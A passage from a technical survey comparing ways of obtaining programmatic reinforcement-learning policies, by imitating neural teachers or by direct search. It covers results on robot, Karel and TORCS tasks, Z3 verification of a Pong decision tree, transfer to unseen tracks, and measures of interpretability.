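Here B(s) is the weighted sum that the test compares with zero, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When the sum is 2, the action is 88% of the first branch's action plus 12% of the second's. When the sum is far from zero, the formula behaves almost like a normal "if".

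Applying these two formulas down to a fixed depth produces one large policy that contains every program up to that depth. Training alternates between two policy-gradient steps, one for the programs' constants and one for the weights w. When the reward stops improving, the method keeps the option with the largest share at each point in the tree and further trains the constants of the remaining program.

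On three of four tasks, the search and the retraining together took fewer environment steps than training the winning structure from scratch. On the fourth, Ant Cross Maze, they took 8 million steps instead of 4 million.

Computing time limits the depth. If a grammar has k rules, each with up to m symbols left to expand, choosing one action can take on the order of (km)ᵈ operations at depth d. For km = 6, that is about 47,000 at depth six and 2 billion at depth twelve. Qiu and Zhu used a depth of six, and their results hardly changed with a depth of five or seven.

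### The comparison with imitation

In the main comparison, a robot had to reach a goal or push an object to one. The score is the final distance from the goal divided by the starting distance, so lower is better and 1 means no progress. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Task | Program trained on reward | Program copied from a network | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Cross Maze | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
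| Ant Random Goal | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Half Cheetah Hurdle | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Pusher | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Qiu and Zhu produced the copied programs with their own version of NDPS, which they modified to use the smooth "if". If both kinds of program had the same controllers available, the copy's loss on Ant Cross Maze must come from imitation and search rather than from the language, because another program in that language slightly outperformed the network.

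In the maze, the goal could be in any of three places. Qiu and Zhu observed that the network reached one of them more reliably than the others, and that the program distilled from it exaggerated this bias, sometimes walking towards that place when the goal was elsewhere. On Half Cheetah Hurdle, much of the program's poor score comes from the teacher, which itself stopped far from the goal.

The programs in the table also depend on networks trained earlier on skills such as walking up or left. Their branches call these networks, and one branch of the maze program combines 95% "up" with 5% "left". When Qiu and Zhu allowed only linear formulas in the branches, the score on Ant Cross Maze worsened from 0.10 to 0.87. The method doesn't need a teacher for the maze, but it does need the skill networks, and people can read only the part of the program that chooses between them.

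Qiu and Zhu also tried PROPEL on standard robot tasks and saw no significant improvement over NDPS. They used their own implementation, so the result isn't conclusive about how well PROPEL works, but it doesn't support the gains Verma and colleagues reported.

### What rounding can destroy

Picking one program out of a blend can remove behaviour that the blend relied on. Suppose training ends with 60% of the weight on a program that always sets a car's pedal to 0.5. The other 40% is on a program that does the same on straight roads but brakes fully, at −1, before a bend. The blend's output before a bend is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, so the car slows down, but if only the program with the larger weight is kept, the car never brakes.

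Hu and colleagues reran Qiu and Zhu's method and measured the policy before rounding, after rounding and after retraining. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over three runs, for that method and for their own, DiPRL. Lower is better, and distances are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Blend | Rounded | Rounded and retrained | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah Hurdle | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
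| Pusher | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ant Random Goal | 1.84 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
| Ant Cross Maze | 2.79 | 6.29 | 4.43 | 1.76 |

Rounding increased the distance on every task, and retraining never recovered the whole loss.

DiPRL pushes the blend towards a single program during training. In its grammar there is one program structure for each depth, so the blend's uncertainty about structure is the entropy

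H = −Σ p_d · log p_d,

where p_d is the share of the structure with depth d. H is 0 when one structure has all the weight and log 6, or about 1.8, when six structures have equal shares. Training maximizes reward minus α(H − H̄), with a small target H̄. The penalty weight α rises while H is above the target and falls once H is below it, so the blend can explore several structures early on and has to settle later.

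The theory behind DiPRL bounds the loss from rounding. If m is the total share of the structures that rounding deletes, then the change in expected reward is at most

Δ · m / (1 − γ), with m ≤ 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

Δ is the largest difference in value between the deleted and the kept parts. For six structures and DiPRL's usual target of 0.1 · log 6, m is at most 16%. With γ = 0.99, this gives a bound of 16Δ on the loss. The bound is weak, but H ended well below the target in the experiments.

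This argument leaves out the part of the rounding where Hu and colleagues replace each smooth "if" with a hard one. Qiu and Zhu don't do this. On Half Cheetah Hurdle, the blend from the older method had already put nearly all its weight on one structure, with an entropy of 0.4% of the maximum. Rounding still cut its reward from 250 to −849, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the hard thresholds. So the entropy penalty can't fully explain DiPRL's success on that task. Qiu and Zhu's programs avoid the loss by keeping the smooth "if", but both branches then always contribute to the action, which makes the program harder to follow.

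The penalty's effect is clearer on DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a weak fixed penalty (α = 0.001), the blend scored 0.94 but the rounded program scored only 0.70. With automatic tuning, both scored 0.95. The score also depends on the tuning target. A target of zero gave 0.61 because it forced the blend to settle too early, and the highest target gave 0.19. Hu and colleagues chose the target on the same tasks they report results for, so another task might need a different one.

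SYMPOL, the direct method by Marton and colleagues, avoids rounding because it optimizes a tree with hard tests from the start. The method begins with room for 255 nodes and prunes the tree afterwards.

### Making the tests part of the task

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues train an ordinary network but change the task so that whatever the network learns is a decision tree. The policy network sees only a lower and an upper bound for each reading, and it can narrow these bounds by choosing a test as its action.

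*Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) gives an example with two readings between 0 and 1. The second reading is 0.23, but the network's input at first contains only its bounds, 0 and 1. The network's first action tests the reading against the midpoint, 0.5. Since 0.23 is smaller, the upper bound drops to 0.5. A second test would use the new midpoint, 0.25, and lower the upper bound to that value. When the network outputs an ordinary action, such as "left", the agent carries it out and the bounds return to 0 and 1 for the next state.

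To write out the tree, one gives the network the initial bounds and looks at the action it outputs. If the action is a test, it becomes a node with two children, and one repeats the process with the bounds that each result would produce. If it is an ordinary action, it becomes a leaf. The tree matches the network exactly, so no performance is lost in copying. Each test carries a small penalty, which discourages needlessly large trees.

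After each ordinary action, the network receives the same initial bounds whatever state the agent has reached, so it can't estimate how good the new state is. Topin and colleagues therefore train a second network that also receives the readings and estimates future reward. Only the first network determines the tree.

Topin and colleagues designed one task, PotholeWorld, to show how imitation fails when trees are small. An agent travels 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, and the other two contain potholes that subtract 5 points each. VIPER's teacher dodges the potholes, but a shallow tree trained to copy it hits some. When Topin and colleagues limited the tree's depth, their method learned to use the first lane wherever the tree was too small to avoid the potholes.

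Without a limit on tree depth, the best version of the new method scored 49.2 out of 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. But the version that used PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, scored only 45.4, with an average tree depth of about one. Staying in the first lane for the whole road scores about 45, so this version had learned little else. On a second task, which involved making items in the right order, all versions scored close to the maximum, and the new method's trees had a depth of about four instead of six.

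Kohler and colleagues then tried the approach on seven even simpler problems. Each had 16 points with two features, and a tree of depth two could sort the points perfectly into two classes. Neither algorithm they tested found the best tree consistently over five runs per problem. To find out why, they computed the gradients exactly and then put the approximations back one at a time. Using a network to approximate either the values or the policy was the main cause of failure.

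This is difficult because many states share the same bounds, and the network must choose the same action in all of them without remembering anything else. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that finding the best memoryless policy under such partial information is NP-hard. In a 2026 paper, Kohler, Akrour and Preux show that reinforcement learning algorithms that train trees directly can be seen as solving problems of this kind, which helps explain why they often fail when learning from scratch. For classification, the 2023 paper gives a reformulation that has no hidden information and can be solved exactly, but that result doesn't extend to control tasks in general.

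### A network that is already a program

For one family of languages, no search over programs is needed because every small network of a common type is already equivalent to a program. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) uses networks built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have a positive z, the rest of the calculation is linear.

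Their example has two inputs, three hidden units and one output:

```
z₁ = −2.7·x₁ − 0.8·x₂ − 0.4
z₂ =  0.2·x₁ + 2.0·x₂ + 0.6
z₃ =  1.0·x₁ − 0.1·x₂ + 1.2
output = −2.0·max(0, z₁) − 2.4·max(0, z₂) + 1.2·max(0, z₃) + 1.4
```

At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the sums are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is on. For all inputs with this pattern, the output is 1.2·z₃ + 1.4, which gives one branch of a program:

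```
if z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 and z₃ > 0
then output = 1.2·x₁ − 0.12·x₂ + 2.84
```

Orfanos and Lelis train a small policy network by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a much larger network to estimate values, and translate only the small one into a program. The program is an oblique decision tree with one branch for each possible pattern of active and inactive units in the policy network. The tree equals the network everywhere, so the representation gap is zero.

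They compared networks with 6 and 32 hidden units against imitation and against Qiu and Zhu's method. The table gives average rewards. "Linear leaves" means a version of VIPER whose leaves hold linear formulas instead of fixed actions.

| Task | VIPER | VIPER, linear leaves | NDPS | Qiu and Zhu | 6 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.2 | −4.2 | −5.8 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
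| Walker | 771 | 4,600 | 3,672 | 5,178 | 4,797 | 5,238 |
| Hopper | 1,165 | 2,052 | 1,646 | 3,535 | 3,715 | 3,749 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,763 | 3,485 | 3,569 | 10,773 | 7,741 | 11,428 |
| Ant | 3,708 | 4,505 | 4,875 | 5,680 | 4,263 | 5,665 |
| Swimmer | 363 | 362 | 335 | 340 | 366 | 271 |
| Bipedal Walker | 193 | 301 | 273 | 274 | 297 | 301 |
| Pendulum | −186 | −225 | −147 | −145 | −137 | −142 |

The scores for NDPS and for Qiu and Zhu's method match those in Qiu and Zhu's paper, so they don't independently confirm them.

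On Half Cheetah, imitation looks like the main problem. The teacher in Qiu and Zhu's experiment earned a reward of 14,627, and NDPS earned 11,058 less. Their direct method used the same language and earned 3,854 less than the teacher, so at least 7,204 points of the NDPS loss came from imitation and search. On Walker, however, much of VIPER's poor score comes from its language. Giving the leaves linear formulas raised its reward from 771 to 4,600, even though it still imitated a teacher. That version of VIPER also beat the six-unit networks on Reacher, Ant and Bipedal Walker.

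The translation produces readable programs only when the network is tiny. With one hidden unit, the program for continuous Mountain Car has one test. Orfanos and Lelis simplified it by hand to "accelerate in the direction you are moving", and the reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2. A network with 32 units has up to 2³² patterns, or about 4 billion, each with its own formula. Roughly 200 to 5,000 of them occurred in 100 test runs, depending on the task. Deleting the rest makes the program shorter, but it no longer matches the network if the agent later reaches an unusual state.

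A person also has to choose the number of units, and the method can't produce loops. Networks shaped like trees can also be hard to train. Hu and colleagues tested DTSemNets, a network design equivalent to an oblique tree. It scored 258 on Lunar Lander, nearly as high as DiPRL, but failed on DoorKey and averaged only 327 out of 500 on CartPole.

### Searching by reward with a learned generator

Languages with loops need a different kind of search. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, which searches over Karel programs without a teacher. It first generates 50,000 random programs and trains a network to turn each program into a list of numbers, called its code, and back. Programs that behave alike should get similar codes even if their text differs, as with "repeat twice: move" and "move, move".

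For a new task, LEAPS samples a batch of codes, decodes them into programs and runs each program. It samples the next batch near the codes whose programs earned the most reward. The codes are continuous, but the search doesn't need the gradient of the reward. In part of the training, a network learns to imitate the actions of random programs, which reverses the usual roles of teacher and student.

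Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, replaced this search with a transformer that writes a program one grammar rule at a time. The state is the unfinished program, the action is the next rule, and the reward comes only when the program is complete. They trained the transformer on the same 50,000 programs and compared the best program it found with the best from LEAPS. The highest possible score is 1.1.

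| Karel task | LEAPS score | Programs tried | Transformer score | Programs tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean house | 0.16 | 3,627 | 0.23 | 59 |
| Four corners | 0.35 | 9,872 | 0.35 | 55 |
| Harvester | 0.61 | 11,708 | 0.66 | 28 |
| Random maze | 0.97 | 295 | 1.00 | 63 |
| Stair climber | 0.74 | 298 | 1.10 | 49 |
| Top off | 0.80 | 30,278 | 0.66 | 63 |

The transformer tried far fewer programs and did worse only on "top off". But a transformer of this type learns from examples labelled with the reward they earned, so someone presumably had to run the 50,000 training programs on the tasks first. Those runs aren't included in the table. Both methods stayed far below the maximum on "clean house" and "four corners", so reward alone did not lead them to good programs there.

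Language models can supply candidates without such a training set. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) uses one to revise programs for Craftax, an open-world survival game. The finished program turns a stated goal into a control program and runs without the language model.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) has a language model write all the weights of a small policy network from a description of the task. In 18 of 18 runs across three environments, the network met its requirement with the highest possible probability, which a verification tool computed exactly. The result is a network instead of a program, but the paper also reports a case where imitation failed. Fitting the network to a set of optimal actions raised its accuracy to 98.4% but made it violate the requirement. The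 language model fixed the problem after one round of feedback from the verification tool.

### What imitation still offers

Imitation needs much less new experience when a good teacher already exists. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, VIPER took 100,000 environment steps to extract a tree, while DiPRL and the neural teacher each had 2 million steps on the classic control tasks and 4 million on DoorKey and Lunar Lander. VIPER therefore used 20 to 40 times fewer steps than DiPRL, but this advantage disappears if the teacher has to be trained first.

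The scores in that comparison don't favour either approach overall:

| Task | Teacher (PPO) | VIPER | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −63 | −68 | −80 |
| Mountain Car | −99 | −97 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Lunar Lander | 283 | 164 | 260 |

Part of the difference on Lunar Lander may come from what each method's programs can express, since VIPER's trees test one reading at a time, while DiPRL's programs can test weighted sums. On the four continuous tasks in the rounding experiment, the same teacher performed poorly, so a program imitating it had little good behaviour to learn.

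Imitation also works with languages that have no useful gradient. Blending requires a smooth version of every construct, and the ReLU translation covers only linear formulas and tests. An imitation loss needs only the candidate program's actions on recorded inputs, so the language can include counters, stacks or loops.

Qiu and Zhu reply that their programs don't need loops, because the agent runs the program again at every step and can repeat an action as long as the same test holds. This works for the car leaving a tight parking space, because its sensors show when to change direction, but not for the robot that has to knock on a door exactly three times.

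Sometimes people want to understand the teacher itself. An engineer whose factory already runs on a neural controller may need to know why the controller closes a valve. A program trained only on reward might control the factory better, but it could use a different strategy, and then reading it wouldn't explain the controller.

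## What do the programs offer that the neural teacher does not?

### A flaw that testing missed

The ability to prove how a policy behaves is the best supported of the benefits people hope to get from programs. The clearest case is a simplified game of Pong built by Bastani and colleagues. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom edge. The game ends when the ball gets past the paddle. A neural teacher earned the maximum score of 250 steps in 50 test games. VIPER turned it into a 31-node decision tree that also played perfectly in tests.

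To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues set out to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and each leaf of the tree gives the paddle one fixed movement, so within any one region of the state space, the next state is a linear function of the current one. The constraint solver Z3 can search such a system for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return in time. If it proves that none exists, the ball returns in time from all of the infinitely many starting states.

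Z3 found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues traced the failure to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and they added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Making the paddle one unit longer also fixed the problem. With either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses.

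This kind of proof needs exact rules for the environment. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the real Atari game, so they couldn't attempt the same proof for it. They had equations for CartPole, but their proof that the pole stays up uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only the first ten steps of a 200-step run.

They also tried to prove that a CartPole tree is stable, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the balance point. Neither the tree nor its teacher was stable. Both still earned the full reward, which only requires the pole not to fall. Bastani and colleagues then switched to a different teacher, a classical control method designed for stability. They proved that the new three-node tree is stable when every reading starts within 0.03 of balance, again using an approximation of the physics. The proof took 3.9 seconds, but it could only confirm stability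 that the tree had already acquired from the new teacher.

### Checks on the program alone

Even without a model of the environment, one can prove how a program responds to its inputs. A policy is robust at a given state if small errors in the inputs don't change its action. For the 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the inputs could shift before the action changed. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so they searched for the nearest box with a different action. This took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. On a neural network, the verification tool Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

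Bastani and colleagues trained that network separately from the tree's teacher, which works from screen images, so that it could use the same seven numbers as the tree. Kohler and colleagues also object that the two times are hard to compare because they come from very different software. When they ran one verification tool on small networks of several sizes, the time fell exponentially as the networks became simpler. Large trees are also slower to check, and DAgger's tree with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from the student's small size, and a small enough network might share it.

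The proofs for TORCS concern smoothness. In 2018, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine reading has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few steps, the accelerator program described earlier moves the accelerator by less than 0.49 between one step and the next. The program is short enough for a person to check this bound by hand. The last term of the PID formula can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.29. The proportional term adds about 0.02, and a switch between the two engine-speed targets adds 0.16. The total is just under 0.48.

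A movement of 0.49 in 20 milliseconds is about half the pedal's travel, so a jerky driver could satisfy this property. Verma and colleagues also proved that the accelerator output stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for normal readings. They call such bounds "not very useful" in TORCS, because the simulator cuts actions off at fixed limits anyway. They also used Z3 to prove a similar smoothness property for a program found by PROPEL, which took 0.49 seconds. This property allows the accelerator to move by up to 0.63, and applies only when the engine reading has changed by less than 0.003.

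None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the road, which would require a model of the car and the track. But even these modest properties could not be proved for the 2018 teacher, which was twice as wide as the largest networks in the published tests of Reluplex.

### Replacing a teacher without explaining it

Imitation introduced the flaw that Z3 found in the Pong tree; the network that the tree copied did not have it. Bastani and colleagues add that they have no way of knowing whether the network has other flaws. The proof that the repaired tree never loses applies only to the tree. Someone who wants a safe Pong player can use the tree in place of the network, but the proof does not establish whether the network itself is safe.

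To explain a teacher, a program must at least act as the teacher does. Fidelity is the share of states in which the two take the same action, and it depends on which states one counts. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measured it for several simple policies copied from networks. One of the networks, trained on Ms. Pac-Man, chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A tree with a single leaf copies that network with 100% fidelity, but we learn nothing from this about how a policy with more varied actions works.

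As in the corridor example, the program that copies the teacher more closely can be the worse replacement. On Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues distilled a deep Q-network into a decision tree and into a set of weighted sums, one per action. The tree matched the network in 78% of states and earned 46% of its reward. The weighted sums matched it in 73% of states but earned 198% of its reward.

How faithfully a program must copy a network to explain it depends on the question. To explain why the network closed a valve, the program must also close the valve in that state, and for a similar reason. If two readings usually rise together, the program may match the network by coincidence while using a different reading. Predicting a long run requires extremely high fidelity. If mismatches are independent, the program must match the network on about 99.93% of steps to have a 50% chance of matching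 an entire 1,000-step run.

A proof that the system never fails under the program carries over to the network only if the two match in every state the proof covers, since a single mismatch could cause a failure. Showing that they match requires analysing the network over all those states, which the program was supposed to make unnecessary. The exception is a translation that is exact by construction, such as the one Orfanos and Lelis use for small ReLU networks.

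### Blocked sensors and unseen tracks

The 2018 experiments also seemed to show that programs work better in new conditions. Verma and colleagues blocked the engine speed and track position sensors at random moments during a drive. A blocked sensor returned an empty reading. The table gives the distance each driver covered before crashing.

| Track | Chance of blocking | NDPS program | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
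| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 1,976 m | 21 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 200 m | 17 m |
| Aalborg | 50% | 1,477 m | 71 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 287 m | 20 m |

The programs did not suffer more than the network, even though these are the only two sensors they use and the network has 27 others. The network had presumably never encountered empty readings in training. It also steered violently under normal conditions, which left little margin for a bad reading. On Aalborg, its steering actions had a standard deviation of 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it spent most of the race close to full lock in one direction or the other. The program's standard deviation was 0.25.

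NDPS programs also completed tracks they had not been trained on. Programs trained on CG-Speedway-1 completed CG Track 2 and E-Road, and those trained on Aalborg completed Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. The networks crashed on all four, although on Ruudskogen they averaged 3,232 metres of a 3,274-metre lap.

PROPEL tested transfer more widely, with 25 seeds for each training track. Each cell of the next table gives the median lap times in seconds, first for the program and then for a DDPG network. "Crash" means that more than half the seeds crashed.

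| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

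The programs finished a lap in 10 of the 20 combinations and the networks in 2. But most of the networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 also crashed on those tracks, so they had no working policy to transfer. Excluding policies trained on those two tracks, the programs finished in 5 of 12 combinations and the networks in 2. The networks were faster than the programs in both combinations they finished.

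PROPEL's decision trees drove about as fast as the networks on G-Track, E-Road and Aalborg, but they transferred successfully in only 3 of the same 12 combinations. This suggests that driving slowly may matter more for transfer than being a program.

### What a more cautious network can do

Rajabpour and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by training networks to drive more slowly. With v for the car's speed, θ for its angle to the track and d for its distance from the centre line, the reward at each step is

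v · (β·cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|).

The original experiments used β = 1, and the new ones used β = 0.5. When the car points straight ahead but is 60% of the way to the edge of the track (θ = 0 and |d| = 0.6), the original reward is 0.4v, so the car gains by accelerating. The new, cautious reward is −0.1v, so the car gains by slowing down.

The table gives average lap times. For cautious networks, the figures cover only the 13 of 30 that learned CG-Speedway-1, which Rajabpour and colleagues call G-Track-1, and the 4 of 15 that learned Aalborg. The last column is the share of these networks that also finished the unseen track.

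| Track | NDPS | Original network | Cautious network | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crash | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crash | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash | 2:46 | 100% |

Neural networks can therefore transfer to these tracks, and the earlier crashes were not caused by an inherent limit of neural policies. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs transfer because the search fails to find faster ones, and that programs that exploited the training track as well as a network does would also crash elsewhere.

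Rajabpour and colleagues' own table suggests that speed does not fully explain which controllers transfer to new tracks. On CG-Speedway-1, the NDPS programs were 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks, yet all three programs finished both unseen tracks, while about a quarter of the networks failed on each. On Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the programs and all of them transferred, but there were only four such networks. A direct test would be to search for faster programs and see whether they crash on new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues did not do this, and they did not repeat the blocked-sensor experiment.

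Restricting what a network can see may help as much as slowing it down. In the Karel grid tasks, LEAPS programs read only the cells next to the agent, while one of the original comparison networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network only the neighbouring cells and its own last action. The last action matters because an agent on a staircase has the same view going up as going down. After training on small grids, each policy moved to a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The table shows its average reward there:

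| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Network, nearby cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair climber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The network with the restricted view did at least as well as the programs on every task. In a maze, for instance, it could learn to follow the right-hand wall, a rule that works on a grid of any size. Part of the advantage previously attributed to programs probably comes from the short list of inputs their language allows.

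### Parking, and a proposal for better tests

The result on the parking task was less clear. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines by adaptive teaching and 15 deep Q-networks, and tested each on 100 starting states from the training range and 100 with tighter gaps.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 tighter cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
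| Average success, training cases | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter cases | 16% | 18% |

On average, the networks do slightly better on the tighter cases, but an engineer needs only one good controller. The two state machines that solved every training case appear to be the same two that solved every tighter case, so choosing by training performance would have worked. Six networks also solved every training case, but none of them solved every tighter case, so choosing a network this way would have failed. This is weak evidence for programs because only two state machines succeeded. The other 28 of 30 attempts failed, so an engineer may need many attempts to get a good one.

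Rajabpour and colleagues propose benchmarks that call for a stack or a queue. In one of them, SparseMaze, corridors are two cells wide, so following a wall no longer works reliably. A network with memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 on the 20 × 20 training mazes and 0.11 on 100 × 100 mazes. FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly revises a program, scored 1.00 on both. After 21 rounds it had produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that uses a queue to explore a map in order of distance.

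The winning program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal from the simulator, whereas the network apparently sensed only nearby cells. A fair test would give both the same inputs, and the paper criticises earlier work for a similar problem. The result also comes from a single FunSearch run.

If networks can't learn such tasks, the programs have to come from direct search or a language model instead of distillation.

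### Can people read the programs?

Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and offered short example programs instead. Other researchers measure interpretability by counting a tree's nodes, but Kohler and colleagues object that a person tracing one decision never visits most of them. They distinguish following a single decision from reading the whole policy, and estimate the difficulty of each without human readers. To do this, they rewrite every policy as plain Python with each operation spelled out. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action to estimate the effort of following one decision, and the file size to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy.

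On classic control tasks, trees were easier than networks by the first measure, in line with earlier user studies. By the second measure, a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Computing time is only a rough substitute for human effort, and neither measure depends on whether the quantities in the program mean anything to the reader.

The Atari Pong tree is readable one decision at a time, but hardly as a whole. Its 769 nodes consist of 384 tests and 385 leaves. If the tree is well balanced, following one decision takes about nine comparisons, which a person can do in a minute. Printed with one node per line, the whole tree would fill about 15 pages, and few people could say what strategy it follows.

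Pruning can shrink such trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* removes rarely visited nodes and reruns the policy to check that the reward stays high enough, since a rarely visited node may still be crucial. On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell from 237 to 206. The rewards varied by about 90 points or more between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The paper measures readability by the number of leaves and says that user studies are still needed.

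Qian and colleagues ran a user study with 50 participants. Each participant saw a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would take in each state. The researchers recorded the participants' answers, response times and trust in the tree. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension, but they present the results only as charts, and participants did not try any other kind of policy for comparison.

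Qian and colleagues also measured reward and fidelity on the full trees, but printed versions pruned to a depth of three for legibility. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tests use unnamed numbers that a network extracts from the screen, so a participant can correctly compare "feature 13" with 0.81 without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Their Lunar Lander tree is easier to understand because it tests physical quantities. For example, one branch fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a cutoff.

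*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that human experts can interpret and edit its extracted programs. The repair of the toy Pong tree is an example of such an edit, but that tree was small, and Z3 had already found a game it could lose.
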